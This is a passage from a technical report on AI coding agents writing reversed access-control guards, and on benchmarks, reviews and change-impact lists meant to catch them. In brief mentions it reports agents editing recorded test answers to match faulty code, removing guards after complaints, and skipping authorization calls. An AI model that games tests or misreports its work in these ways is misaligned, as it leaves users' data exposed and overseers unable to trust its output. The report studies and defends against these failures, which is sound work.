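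GPT-5.5's own score suggests the effect is real. It passed every check in 38.13% of the test scenarios, more than GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, even though 17% of its policies were not valid Cedar. Of its valid policies, 46% were correct, close to the trained model's 47%. Zhou and colleagues leave GPT-5.5 out of their main comparison because it helped build the scenarios. The 46% figure is only suggestive, because a model's valid policies may be the ones for easier requirements.

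The small trained model scored 43.44% on CedarBench, which has a different origin from AutoCedar, so it had learned more than patterns specific to AutoCedar. Zhou and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 on CedarBench, so it is unknown whether the small model would still beat them there.

### Translating rules back into English

A person can also check a policy without reading a policy language, if software turns the rules back into sentences. Habib and colleagues built this into NGAC-IR, a successor to their earlier system for turning policy sentences into formal rules. A model records each sentence's meaning in a fixed template, and ordinary software compiles the templates into a policy. The *back-translation* check then works as follows:

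1. Software writes each rule as a plain English sentence.
2. A separate model call compares it with the original sentence. The model also sees the two sentences before it, so that it can tell who "he" or "the user" is.
3. The model decides whether the original states that rule, and whether it names the same resource or a broader, narrower or different one.
4. Five simple checks, which use no model, look for other signs of a misreading, such as a sentence with "may" or "must" that produced no permission or duty.
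5. A person reviews anything that either step flags.

Checking a policy against its written requirements works well for finding reversed rules, because "a teacher may not delete a grade" contradicts "a teacher may delete a grade". When the researchers swapped permissions and prohibitions in 120 rules, the model caught all 120. It also caught 90.8% of the permissions they had widened to cover a broader resource, compared with 9.2% for the earlier system's structural checks.

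The check sent 75 sentences (10.5%) to a person when run on the system's real output for 714 sentences. These included 26 of the 31 sentences the system had got wrong. Another 24 had minor problems, and 25 were correct. If the reviewer fixed every error among the 75, five wrong sentences would be left. Three of those five had lost a condition, so the remaining rule still closely resembled the original.

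The same model extracted the rules and judged them, so it might have repeated its own misreadings when judging. Habib and colleagues repeated the check with a judge from another model family, which found 24 of the 31 errors. The two judges together found all but four. The researchers themselves decided which sentences were wrong, but they did not know which system had produced each output.

Back-translation compares a rule only with the requirement it was written from, so it cannot detect anything the document left out. If the owner wrote "everyone except students may delete grades", the check would approve Version C.

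### What a proved policy leaves open

A proof about a policy covers only what someone approved as the intended rule. An owner who approves "anyone except students" as a ceiling will get a proof that Version C respects it. The proof also assumes that the application uses the policy correctly. As Cedar's introduction explains, the application has to call the engine before each operation and then act on the answer. A programmer or a coding agent can reverse the decision at that point:

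```python
if is_authorized(caller, "deleteGrade", grade):
    raise Forbidden()
grade.delete()
```

The policy is right and the engine evaluates it correctly, but the application denies access to everyone the engine approves and grants it to everyone else. This is the same error as in Version A, but it is in code that the solver did not check.

The application can also omit the call to the engine, as the agent did on 11 older routes in the audit of AI-built applications. Or it can send the engine the wrong information. If the page for deleting a grade sends the action `readGrade`, a student who may read their own grade can delete it. If people can choose their own role when they register, as in some of the backends that Khan audited, an impostor can register as an administrator and the engine will correctly approve their requests.

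Conditions can also be lost when a policy is exported to the engine. NGAC-IR records conditions such as "before registration closes", but NIST's Policy Machine, the engine Habib and colleagues used, cannot check them. As a result, 98 of 715 permissions (13.7%) in the ordinary export applied at all times. The researchers recommend a stricter export that omits these permissions, so that the engine refuses the requests until the application checks the condition itself.

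A proof about the policy cannot reveal any of these faults because the solver does not analyze the application's code. Finding them still requires two-sided tests that send requests through the running application.

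## Whether benchmarks of code models measure this failure

Most of the well-known benchmarks of code models have few or no access-control tasks, and those that have them don't report backwards guards separately. Benchmarks give many models the same programming tasks and score their code, usually by running it, so they should be a good way to measure how often models write backwards guards, which no audit of deployed applications has counted.

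### Benchmarks of function

SWE-bench is the best-known family of benchmarks for coding agents. Its original tasks come from bug reports and feature requests in open-source Python projects, and later versions add other languages and harder tasks. A model changes the project's code, and the benchmark then runs tests that the project's developers wrote. Some of these tests failed until the developers made their own fix, and others passed both before and after it. The model solves the task only if all of them pass with its change.

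One of the original projects is Django, a web framework with its own permission system, so a few tasks may involve access rules. The result of such a task depends on which callers the developers tested. A guard like Version C passes if they tested only that an administrator can open a page, but fails if the project already had a test that visitors are refused. The benchmark counts each task only as solved or unsolved, so even a near-perfect score is little evidence of how well a model handles access decisions.

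### Security benchmarks that score other weaknesses

Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, publishes one of the most widely quoted figures on the security of generated code. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes the method. Each of 80 tasks asks a model to complete one function from a comment, and Veracode's scanner then looks for a known weakness. The tasks cover four languages and four weaknesses:

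- SQL injection
- cross-site scripting, in which a page runs an attacker's code in another visitor's browser
- log injection, in which a user's text forges entries in a log
- weak cryptography

None of the four deals with which users may perform which actions. The method also doesn't test whether the function works, beyond checking that its syntax is valid, so a function that refused every caller could pass.

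Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) again used 80 tasks, and more than 100 models had an average pass rate of 56%. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 as the best of the latest 11 models, at 68%. The average doesn't describe any of the weaknesses well. In the spring results, models passed 86% of the cryptography tasks and 82% of the SQL injection tasks, but only 15% of the cross-site scripting tasks and 13% of the log injection tasks. Adding a fifth category for access control could have raised or lowered the average.

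CWEval and DualGauge test the same code for both functionality and security. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) describes both as benchmarks of single functions. An access rule can fit into one function if the function takes the caller as an input, as `may_delete` does. But Version A would pass a test of `may_delete` alone, because its rule is correct and the fault is in the code that uses the rule. Such a test also can't show whether an application calls the function on every route.

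*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) describes DualGauge as a benchmark of 307 tasks in Python, C++ and JavaScript, some of them small web programs. The benchmark runs the code, and a language model judges whether each test passed. DualGauge's developers report that even the strongest model solved fewer than 15% of the tasks both correctly and securely in any language. Farinha ran 59 of the Python tasks and mentions weaknesses such as log injection and path traversal (using a file name to escape from the permitted folder), but does not mention access rules.

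Farinha also found that the judge sometimes passed code it should not have. In two tasks, the code did not run as the tests intended, but the judge read it and marked every security test as passed. In another task, which tested for endless loops, the judge passed a program that was still running when the system stopped it after 60 seconds. Such a judge could easily accept a guard that looks correct but allows or denies the wrong requests.

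SecureVibeBench gives coding agents larger tasks, based on cases where human programmers introduced a vulnerability. The tasks come from C and C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz. This Google service feeds programs random inputs and looks mainly for crashes and memory errors, which wrong access decisions usually don't cause.

### Authorization in BaxBench

BaxBench comes closer, because its tasks are complete web backends. Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *BaxBench*, wrote 28 scenarios, such as a shopping cart and a messaging board, and asked models to build each in 14 frameworks, making 392 tasks. The prompt lists the application's operations and the format of each request and reply. The benchmark starts the finished application, runs functional tests, and then tries attacks written by security experts. It reports two rates:

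pass@1 = programs that pass every functional test / all programs

sec_pass@1 = programs that pass every functional test and resist every attack / all programs

Ten of the 28 scenarios have an access control label. CWE-284 (improper access control) covers both missing and wrong restrictions, and CWE-863 covers incorrect checks. The next table shows the percentage of attacks under these labels that succeeded against programs that had passed every functional test. It combines results from 11 models released by early 2025.

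| Scenario | Label | No security reminder | General reminder | Reminder naming the weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing secrets | CWE-284 | 51% | 48% | 37% |
| Storing secrets | CWE-863 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Sharing images | CWE-284 | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Searching files | CWE-284 | 22% | 26% | 7% |
| Extracting video frames | CWE-284 | 18% | 14% | 7% |
| Creating user accounts | CWE-284 | 2% | 2% | 1% |
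| Storing credit cards | CWE-284 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Shopping cart | CWE-284 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Mailing-list subscriptions | CWE-863 | 5% | 7% | 6% |
| Logging in | CWE-863 | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Warehouse page | CWE-863 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some of these labels probably don't measure access rules. For file search and video frames, the CWE-284 rate equals the path traversal rate under all three prompts, most likely because one attack triggers both labels. An attacker who escapes from a folder with a crafted file name gains improper access, but not because the application confused one kind of caller with another.

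The secret-storage result is more worrying because, without a security reminder, about half of the otherwise working programs failed to protect something from an unauthorized caller. The label doesn't show whether they had no check or a wrong one. Vero and colleagues print one attack in full, a code injection against a calculator. They give only labels for the authorization attacks, so it is unclear which callers those attacks use.

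The table counts security faults only in programs that pass their functional tests, and a check that refuses legitimate users makes a program fail those tests. Versions A and B would both be excluded for this reason, so the low rates for CWE-863 don't necessarily mean that models rarely write wrong checks.

The last two columns suggest that a warning helps less with access rules than with some other weaknesses. In the image-sharing scenario, naming the weaknesses cut cross-site scripting from 68% of programs to 16%, but access-control failures fell only from 27% to 22%. In the mailing-list scenario, they didn't fall at all. This may be because the fix for cross-site scripting is much the same in every application, so naming the weakness is enough of a hint, while a reminder to avoid "incorrect authorization" doesn't specify who is authorized.

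### How BaxBench would score a backwards guard

Suppose BaxBench included the school-records application. Its functional tests have the teacher and the administrator delete a grade, and one attack tries the same thing as somebody else. The result depends on who the attacker is:

| Guard | Result if the attacker is a student | Result if the attacker is a visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guard | correct and secure | correct and secure |
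| Version A | incorrect | incorrect |
| Version B | incorrect | incorrect |
| Version C | correct and secure | correct but insecure |
| No guard | correct but insecure | correct but insecure |

The combined score penalises Versions A and B, but it puts them in the same group as a program that won't start. Version C either passes or looks just like a missing check.

A program that refuses legitimate users can also prevent a benchmark's attacks from running. Farinha describes a login service, written by Claude Opus 4.5, that rejected requests with unexpected fields. The functional test sent a valid user's email address and password with an unnecessary name, and the service refused the login. One of the three security tests tried to log in the same way, was refused, and stopped without a result, so Farinha recorded the program's security as "not assessed". A backwards guard could similarly stop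 any attack that has to begin with an ordinary user's request.

Farinha counts only one to four security tests per scenario and 13 types of weakness in the whole benchmark. In two scenarios the security tests always end without a result, so no program can ever count as secure. (The judge's false passes were in DualGauge. BaxBench decides by running attacks.)

These criticisms come from an experiment on whether security requirements help a model write safer code. Farinha gave Claude Opus 4.5 requirements selected from a security manual and had it build each of the 28 scenarios once:

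| Prompt | Correct | Correct and secure | Security not assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26 | 17 | 5 |
| With requirements from the manual | 21 | 18 | 10 |
| Naming the weaknesses that the attacks test | 27 | 23 | 7 |

With the manual's requirements in the prompt, the share of correct programs that were also secure rose from 65% to 86%, but fewer programs were correct. Six scenarios that had passed with the ordinary prompt failed. In four of the six, the program was stricter than the task required. One rejected the test's five-character password, and another would not start with the 11-character secret the benchmark supplied.

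The functional tests counted these refusals as errors, although a careful owner might want some of them. In a parallel run with a coding agent, Farinha replaced weak passwords and similar test values with ones that met published standards. The number of correct and secure programs then rose from 16 to 20 among those written with the requirements and stayed at 17 among the others. This isn't strong evidence that the requirements work, because Farinha chose the changes after seeing the results, wrote the manual, and was the only person to classify the failures. It does show that the number of wrongful refusals depends on who decides which refusals are wrongful.

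BaxBench scores are also too high, because programs can have faults that the benchmark's attacks don't test for. Von Arx and colleagues, some of whom also built BaxBench, had GPT-5 write a new set of tests for the same scenarios. Their system accepts an attack only if it succeeds against a vulnerable program and fails against a repaired copy. It discards any repair that breaks the functional tests, so a copy that refuses everyone would not count as repaired.

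Among 2,227 programs that passed both sets of functional tests, the new attacks found more than twice as many insecure programs as the original attacks, but missed 164 that the original attacks had caught. The comparison also exposed two faulty functional tests and two ambiguous specifications in BaxBench. But GPT-5 inferred the required behaviour from each scenario's description, relying partly on its own assumptions. If it inferred the wrong rule for who should have access, its functional tests and attacks could share the mistake.

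On 4 October 2026, the BaxBench leaderboard gave Claude Opus 4.5, by then an older model, 86% for correct programs and 56% for correct and secure ones. Von Arx and colleagues built 40 new scenarios, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 83% and 36% on the same two measures. None of these figures measures access control separately, because they all cover every weakness together.

### Course applications with five kinds of caller

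*Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code* (Cheng, 2026) presents a benchmark that closely resembles the school example. It contains a course-management application written in PHP, JavaScript and Python versions, each with the same five kinds of caller: administrator, teacher, assistant, student and visitor.

The benchmark has 37 functional tests and 26 security tests, six of which concern access control. The functional tests check that permitted callers can do their work and that others are refused. The security tests send hostile requests, such as an attempt to reach another course's data. For each type of attack, they also include an authorized action that should succeed. The tests check the database as well as the server's reply, much like the tests in Liu and colleagues' repair benchmark.

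At the start, every functional test passes and every security test fails. The experiment then works as follows:

1. A model receives one failing security test and the relevant code, and explains the fault.
2. The model writes a small patch.
3. Cheng reruns that security test and all the functional tests for the application.
4. In one version of the experiment, the model gets a second attempt if the first patch fails, with more of the code if it needs it.

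Adding up the results for the three applications gives these totals:

| Model | Repaired in one attempt without breaking a functional test | Repaired in up to two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 8 of 26 | 17 of 26 |
| GLM-5 | 8 of 26 | 20 of 26 |

With two attempts, the models together made 40 security tests pass, but three of those repairs broke a functional test. That is about 8%, the same share as in the repair benchmark, though from far fewer patches. Without the functional tests, all 40 would have counted as successes.

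The experiment measures how well models repair known faults, not how often they write new ones. Every application passes its functional tests at the start, so none can begin with a guard that refuses a teacher whose access those tests check. The models are also given the test they must pass. Cheng groups the main results by language and model, so they include no separate figure for the six access-control tests.

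Cheng also asked the models to list possible vulnerabilities from each caller's point of view. For the Python application, both models named the fewest kinds of entry point for the visitor. ChatGPT-5 named four, compared with five or six for the other callers, and GLM-5 named two, compared with three or four. Each number comes from a single answer, and a visitor can reach less of the application anyway. It would still be useful to know whether models tend to overlook the caller overlooked in Version C.

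### How the benchmarks compare

| Benchmark | Access-control tasks | Tests refusals | Tests wrong callers as well as visitors | Code must also work for legitimate callers | Counts inverted guards separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | a few, by chance | if the project's tests do | if the project's tests do | yes | no |
| Veracode | none | no | no | no | no |
| CWEval, DualGauge | unclear | unclear | unclear | yes | no |
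| SecureVibeBench | unlikely | unclear | unclear | yes | no |
| BaxBench | 10 of 28 scenarios | yes | unclear | yes | no |
| Cheng's course applications | 6 of 26 security tests | yes | wrong callers yes, visitors unclear | yes | no |

Benchmarks designed for access control fill some of the gaps, but none has a model write an application's guards from scratch. CedarBench and the RAISE experiments test policies written in Cedar, and the RAISE experiments also distinguish policies that grant too much access from those that grant too little. The repair benchmark and the detection benchmark both start from code with a known vulnerability.

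### What a direct measurement would need

A benchmark could measure this failure directly by having models build small applications, then testing every operation with every kind of caller. Each task would need a complete decision table, agreed before any model writes code, to settle whether a refusal is wrongful and avoid disputes like the one over short passwords.

The tasks should state the same rule in different ways, because a model might handle one wording correctly and reverse another. For deleting a grade, these three sentences all give the same table:

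- Only the record's teacher and administrators may delete a grade.
- Refuse to delete a grade if the caller is neither the record's teacher nor an administrator.
- Nobody may delete a grade unless they are the record's teacher or an administrator.

"Students may not delete grades" does not belong on the list because it does not specify whether a visitor may delete them, yet real owners write sentences like that. Farinha distinguishes between a model that cannot implement a requirement and one that did not know the requirement applied. To separate the two, a benchmark could give some models the complete rule and others an ordinary request, such as "build a gradebook for my school". Errors with the complete rule would show that the model has trouble writing guards, and additional errors with the ordinary request would show how well it guesses what the owner wants.

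The models should not see the negative tests. On the BaxBench leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5's score for correct and secure programs rose from 56% to 69% when the prompt named the weaknesses that the attacks would test. A hint such as "check that visitors cannot delete grades" would reveal even more about the tests. These tests should also include callers not mentioned in the prompt, such as an account with a blank role.

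The results would then show, for each operation, which callers the guard admits and refuses. With four callers, 15 of the 16 possible tables are wrong, and they fall into three groups:

| Behaviour | Number of wrong tables | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Admits everyone | 1 | A missing check, or a guard that never refuses |
| Refuses everyone | 1 | A guard that always refuses, or a feature that doesn't work |
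| Admits some callers and refuses others | 13 | An inverted guard |

The tests alone can therefore distinguish an inverted guard from a missing one for most wrong tables. Someone would have to read the code only when the application treats everyone alike. The tests must still confirm that each refusal is deliberate, because a program with no guard might crash when a visitor, who has no ID, tries to delete something.

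Testing the code only once, at the end, would miss what happens when an owner notices a broken feature. The benchmark could add a second stage in which the agent receives a complaint such as "teachers can't delete grades" and changes the code. Some agents might remove the guard, as in the audit of 200 AI-built applications. Rerunning all the tests would show how many inverted guards became missing checks.

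Such a benchmark would need many tasks, because full inversions may be rare. If a model makes no errors in *n* independent tasks, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% would therefore take about 300 tasks without an error. BaxBench's ten scenarios with access-control labels give 140 programs across the 14 frameworks, but these programs are not fully independent because they share only ten sets of rules. A small sample can also miss a large difference. Farinha calculated that 28 pairs of programs gave only about a 14% chance of detecting an improvement of 12.5 percentage points.

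### One score and what it hides

The main results should be two separate rates. The wrongful permit rate is the share of callers who should be refused but get in. The wrongful refusal rate is the share of entitled callers whom the guard turns away. If a single number is needed as well, one candidate is *Youden's index*, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating medical tests:

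J = (entitled callers admitted / all entitled callers) + (other callers refused / all other callers) − 1

This equals one minus the two error rates. For deleting a grade, the guards score as follows:

| Guard | Entitled callers admitted | Other callers refused | J | Decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guard | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 | 100% |
| Version C | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 75% |
| No guard | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 | 50% |
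| Refuse everyone | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Version B | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | −0.5 | 25% |
| Version A | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | −1 | 0% |

A negative Youden's index (J) means the guard does worse than one that treats everyone alike. In this example, J only restates the share of correct decisions on a different scale, because two callers are entitled and two are not. The two measures differ when the groups are unequal in size. If only the administrator may perform an operation, a guard that refuses all four callers gets 75% of its decisions right but has a J of 0.

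The index does not measure harm. Version C scores 0.5 and gets 75% of its decisions right, yet it admits every visitor. A guard that admits anyone who has logged in also scores 0.5, but only people with accounts can exploit it. A benchmark should therefore report the wrongful permit rate for each kind of caller as well as the overall rate.

Averaging over many guards loses still more information. A model that writes nine correct guards and one copy of Version A averages (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. A model that writes six correct guards and four copies of Version C also averages (6 + 2)/10 = 0.8. The first model's application has one operation open to the wrong people, and a teacher will complain as soon as they try to use it. The second model's application has four operations open to every visitor, and the people entitled to use them will notice nothing wrong.

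## Directing human and automated review at access decisions

Taimur Khan said a human security reviewer would have caught the Lovable application's reversed guard in seconds. No experiment seems to have timed reviewers on a fault like this, but several have measured how often people and models notice other small faults in code. The results depend heavily on what the reviewer is looking for.

### How often people notice

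In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers to review a 160-line Java change that registers new users of a website. The researchers had planted two flaws in it. The code stored passwords using MD5, an outdated algorithm, and it wrote the user's password to a log file if the database returned an error. Some reviewers got no special instructions. The researchers told the rest to look for security problems, and gave some of those a checklist as well.

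| Instructions | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| The same, with a seven-item checklist written for this change | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

A one-sentence instruction made a large difference. The checklists added little, even though both checklists had items that pointed to the two flaws. Reviewers who didn't get the instruction often said they had focused on something else, such as readability, and one assumed that a separate security assessment would follow.

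Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws before they read the checklist. That fits Khan's claim about security reviewers, but the engineers, too, knew the exercise was about security.

A reviewer can also recognise a logged password or MD5 without knowing the application. The Lovable guard is nearly as easy to recognise, because code that turns away every logged-in user looks odd to anyone who reads it. Version C is harder to catch because it refuses students, as the school wants, and the reviewer has to think of visitors to see the problem. Khan is therefore more likely to be right about Version B than about Version C.

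AI assistance seems to leave more of this work to the reviewer. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers who use AI assistants, found that they now think about security mainly when reviewing code and less when writing it. Their trust in the assistant had little to do with how sensitive the code was, and experience did not reliably predict who did well. The sample is small, but the shift matters if ordinary review finds as little as it did in the first row of the table.

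### How often models notice

Models review code very well when it is short and comes with a written statement of what it should do. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, gave six small current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, pairs of correct and faulty programs with their requirements. The models accepted about 1% of the faulty programs. The faults included wrong operators, though Farrag gives no separate figure for flipped conditions.

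False alarms were more common. The models rejected 10.6% of the programs labeled correct when Farrag asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. Many of the rejected programs turned out to be faulty, and with corrected labels the rates were 3.7% and 5.9%.

These results are much better than those in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), which tested older models. Those models rejected 42% to 61% of supposedly correct programs on average, depending on the prompt, while Farrag's models rejected 15% to 20% when scored the same way.

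Even a low false-alarm rate is a nuisance when real faults are rare. If one guard in 100 is backwards, a reviewer with Farrag's 5.9% false-alarm rate would raise about six false alarms for each real fault. Applying the suggested fixes automatically would also be risky, because when the models rejected correct programs, 35 of their 121 fixes failed the tests or did not run.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tested 12 models on descriptions of computer hardware, found that reviewers missed natural faults more often than planted ones. The main problem, however, was still that they rejected correct descriptions.

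Access control is harder because the requirement is usually missing and the guard may be in another file. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, collected 69 endpoints (functions that answer requests) from before and after developers fixed an access-control fault. They asked for access-control faults in a named endpoint and ran the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in three ways:

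| Set-up | Faulty versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged | Near misses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads code selected for the endpoint | 46.7% | 11.1% | 14 of 31 |
| The model explores the whole project through Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% | 27 of 31 |
| The model explores the whole project through Codex | 97.1% | 22.9% | 30 of 31 |

The percentages are averages over 35 projects. The researchers made each near miss by changing a developer's fix so that the attack worked again. For example, they required a weaker permission or logged a failed check without stopping the request. Like an inverted guard, these changes leave in place a check that looks right, though none of them reverses a comparison.

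The agents' detection rates somewhat overstate how well they locate faults. On another 41 faulty endpoints, Claude Code flagged 34, but only 21 of its reports pointed to within five lines of the operation that an attacker would abuse. The attackers in the study have accounts, so the figures also don't measure how often a model would notice Version C's visitor.

The agents probably did well partly because they had instructions on where to look and what to look for. In Duarte and colleagues' experiment, an undirected agent found only three of 30 vulnerabilities. A model's general review can lose focus, just as a person's can. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) found that the tool often missed serious vulnerabilities and commented mostly on style and typing errors.

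Reviewers also raise false alarms when they see too little of the project. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) sorted 5,896 false alarms by cause. A major cause, for both model-based and traditional tools, was that the tool stopped following function calls too early. A reviewer that stops before it reaches a guard will report that the guard is missing.

### Reassuring words

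A developer might describe the change to Version C as "Stop students from deleting grades". The description is true, but it could make a reviewer less careful.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how models respond to false notes about C and C++ functions. Some notes claimed that a missing check was present and cited a line number, so the model could have verified the claim. One DeepSeek model detected 75% of vulnerable functions when given true notes about the same operations, but only 64% when given these false ones. Detection fell by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of seven other models.

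False notes that a check was *missing* did not cause this harm. With them, the same DeepSeek model correctly cleared 79% of safe functions, up from 67%, apparently because it looked for the check and found it. Models thus tend to investigate warnings but accept reassurances, which is a problem for inverted guards, where the check is present but backwards.

Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. A better method was to check each note against the code in a separate request, then show the reviewer which notes were false. This recovered 12 percentage points of accuracy for one model. The gain for a second model was half as large and could have been due to chance.

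The wording of a prompt can also change a model's verdict. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight older models on identical code with different introductions. When the prompt stressed that recognising safe code keeps development moving, the models found on average 25 percentage points fewer of the vulnerable C and C++ functions than with a neutral prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 28 points fewer when told that an earlier analysis had marked the code safe than when told it had marked the code vulnerable. In the same comparison, GPT-5.2 found nine points more.

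These cues changed how often the models flagged code but did not make them better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. About half of the functions they flagged were vulnerable, however the code's author was described. Random guessing would have done about as well, because half of all the functions in the set were vulnerable.

A model reviewer should receive the code and the intended rule, without the author's name, the author's summary or any earlier verdict. Comments in the code are harder to remove, but a separate request can have the reviewer check each one as a claim. If a comment reads "only teachers can delete", the reviewer would check whether anyone else can get past the guard.

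Yang and colleagues built this suspicion into a tool called FLINT. A model lists the operations that need protection and the checks that seem to protect them. Ordinary software then verifies each check, and FLINT keeps treating an operation as a problem unless a check passes verification. The researchers gave FLINT 2,926 false claims about protection, and none led it to clear an operation known to be unguarded. FLINT also found 112 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 44 popular applications. In 41 of these, the application checked the wrong object, and in 40 it had no check.

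The tradeoff is that FLINT raises more false alarms. It flagged 27.2% of the fixed endpoints, about twice as many as Claude Code, because it keeps reporting an operation when it cannot verify a genuine guard.

### Why it is not enough to find protection

Lovable's pre-publication scan, as Albergotti described it, checked only whether Supabase's access controls were switched on. These two statements would satisfy such a scan:

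```sql
alter table grades enable row level security;
create policy "Protect grades" on grades
  for select using (auth.role() <> 'authenticated');
```

The first statement switches on row-level security. The second lets callers read grades only if they have *not* logged in. The next table compares this with other settings:

| Row-level security on the grades table | Who can read grades through the site | Result of the scan |
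|---|---|---|
| Off | Everyone | Fail |
| On, with no policies | Nobody | Pass |
| On, with a policy that is always true | Everyone | Pass |
| On, with the reversed policy above | Visitors only | Pass |
| On, with the correct policy | The people the school intended | Pass |

The scan catches one of the four wrong settings. Also checking for a policy would catch the second row but still miss the reversed rule. Trying to read the table as a visitor would expose the reversed rule but raise a false alarm for a public list of school holidays.

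Albergotti's description dates from May 2025, so later versions of the scan may check more.

### Deciding which changes to review

A reviewer who must look for access-control faults in every change will soon stop looking carefully. Software can pick out the changes that deserve this attention, for example those that:

- edit or remove a guard, a role or a database policy
- add a route or a new way to reach existing data
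- change how the application identifies callers or assigns their roles
- edit a test that expects a refusal

Code-hosting services such as GitHub can require a particular person's approval when a change touches certain files. This approval rule works best when the access checks are all in one place. It can miss a change elsewhere, such as a registration form that starts accepting a role from the user's request.

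For a small application it is safer to compare access decisions after every change, whatever files it touches. The school application's 240 short tests run quickly enough for that. The list of sensitive files then only determines which code changes a person also needs to read.

### Listing the decisions that changed

*Change-impact analysis* compares two versions of a policy and finds the requests they treat differently. Let P_old be the policy that the code implemented before the change and P_new the one it implements afterwards:

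- newly allowed = { q ∈ Q : P_old(q) = refuse and P_new(q) = allow }
- newly refused = { q ∈ Q : P_old(q) = allow and P_new(q) = refuse }

Margrave, a 2005 tool that Shen lists among methods for verifying policies, does this for XACML. It turns both versions into decision diagrams, combines them and reports the requests whose answers differ. Nobody has to write down the intended policy first. Cedar's solver can make the same comparison, as it did for the merged rule that stopped interns from seeing their lists.

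When the guards are in ordinary code, a tool can run both versions of the application and send each the same requests. Unlike a solver, the tool checks only the callers and situations that someone thought to include.

Here is the change from the correct guard to Version C, as a reviewer would normally see it:

```diff
-    if not may_delete(caller, grade):
+    if caller.role == "student":
         raise Forbidden()
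```

The tool tries to delete a grade as each of the four callers, before and after the change:

| Caller | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor | refuse | allow |
| Student | refuse | refuse |
| Record's teacher | allow | allow |
| Administrator | allow | allow |

Only the visitor's answer has changed, so the reviewer gets a list with one line: "Visitors may now delete grades."

The change to Version A would produce four lines, and the change to Version B three. If the tool also tries a teacher from another class and an account with a made-up role, Version C produces two more lines.

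Ordinary software should write these sentences from a fixed template. If the model that wrote Version C also summarised it, the summary might say "students can no longer delete grades". That would be misleading, because students could not delete grades before and the summary leaves out the visitor.

The list shows only changes, so it misses errors that were already in the old version. If the old version let visitors delete grades and the new one still does, no line appears. Someone therefore has to approve a complete table of access decisions once before relying on lists of changes. AutoCedar has a similar approval step before a policy exists.

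### Approving the list and keeping the answers

Someone other than the author of the change should approve the list. When a coding agent writes the code, the owner can approve it, since they don't need to read Python to know that visitors should not delete grades. The owner may have caused the mistake by asking the agent only to "stop students from deleting grades", but they can still catch it because the list includes visitors, whom the request did not mention.

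Another session of the same model is a poor substitute because it may make the same mistake. A model can still help by comparing each line with the owner's written rules, which is closer to the task that Farrag's reviewers did well.

Newly allowed requests need the most care, because users seldom report them. Shen gives the example of Capital One, which took four months after the original misconfiguration to discover a breach affecting more than 100 million people. A team short of time could ask for two approvals for changes that open access and one for changes that only close it.

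In the example, the head of the school rejects the line, and the tool records "visitor, delete grade: refuse" as a test. The developer then repairs the guard. If an agent later writes Version C again, the test fails before anyone has to review the code.

The expected answer comes from the head of the school, so the test does not copy the code's mistake. The agent must not be able to edit the recorded answers, or it could change the test to match the code, as agents did in the memory experiment. When the school wants a change, the approver accepts the new line and the tool updates the test.

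The evidence for this procedure is indirect. Braz and colleagues' results support giving reviewers a specific task, and Farrag's results support giving models a written rule, but neither study compares reviewing a list of changed decisions with reviewing the code.

### Cost, fatigue and undecided rules

Computing time is a small part of the cost. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code with the DeepSeek model cost 0.19 yuan (about three US cents) and took a median of 167 seconds per endpoint. At that rate, reviewing an application with 220 routes would cost about $6. Building the test accounts and records and keeping them up to date takes more effort.

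FLINT reported a problem in 385 of 786 request handlers across five whole applications, far too many for a reviewer to read with care, so its developers rank the reports. Of 24 top-ranked reports that they read, eight were real or plausible vulnerabilities, seven had little impact and nine were not faults.

A list of changed decisions has a different weakness. Most lines will describe changes the owner asked for, so an owner who has approved 50 in a row may approve the next without reading it. But as long as the test accounts and records are sound, each line describes a real change, and a code edit that only tidies up the guards produces no lines.

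A grouped line such as "Parents may now read grades, reports and timetables" is easier to check than three separate lines. The tool should put newly allowed requests from visitors at the top. A team could also apply mutation analysis to the reviewer by occasionally inserting a false line to see if the reviewer rejects it, much as airports add images of fictional weapons to X-ray scans.

Some lines will involve questions nobody has considered, such as whether a teacher may delete grades in a colleague's class. Shen points out that verification requires people to write down their security goals, which takes time and knowledge of the system. Asking about one changed decision at a time spreads out that work but does not remove it. The owner should be able to answer "not decided", and the application should refuse the requests in question until someone decides. This could lock out people with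 a good reason to get in, so the school also needs a quick way to handle complaints.

### Who is responsible

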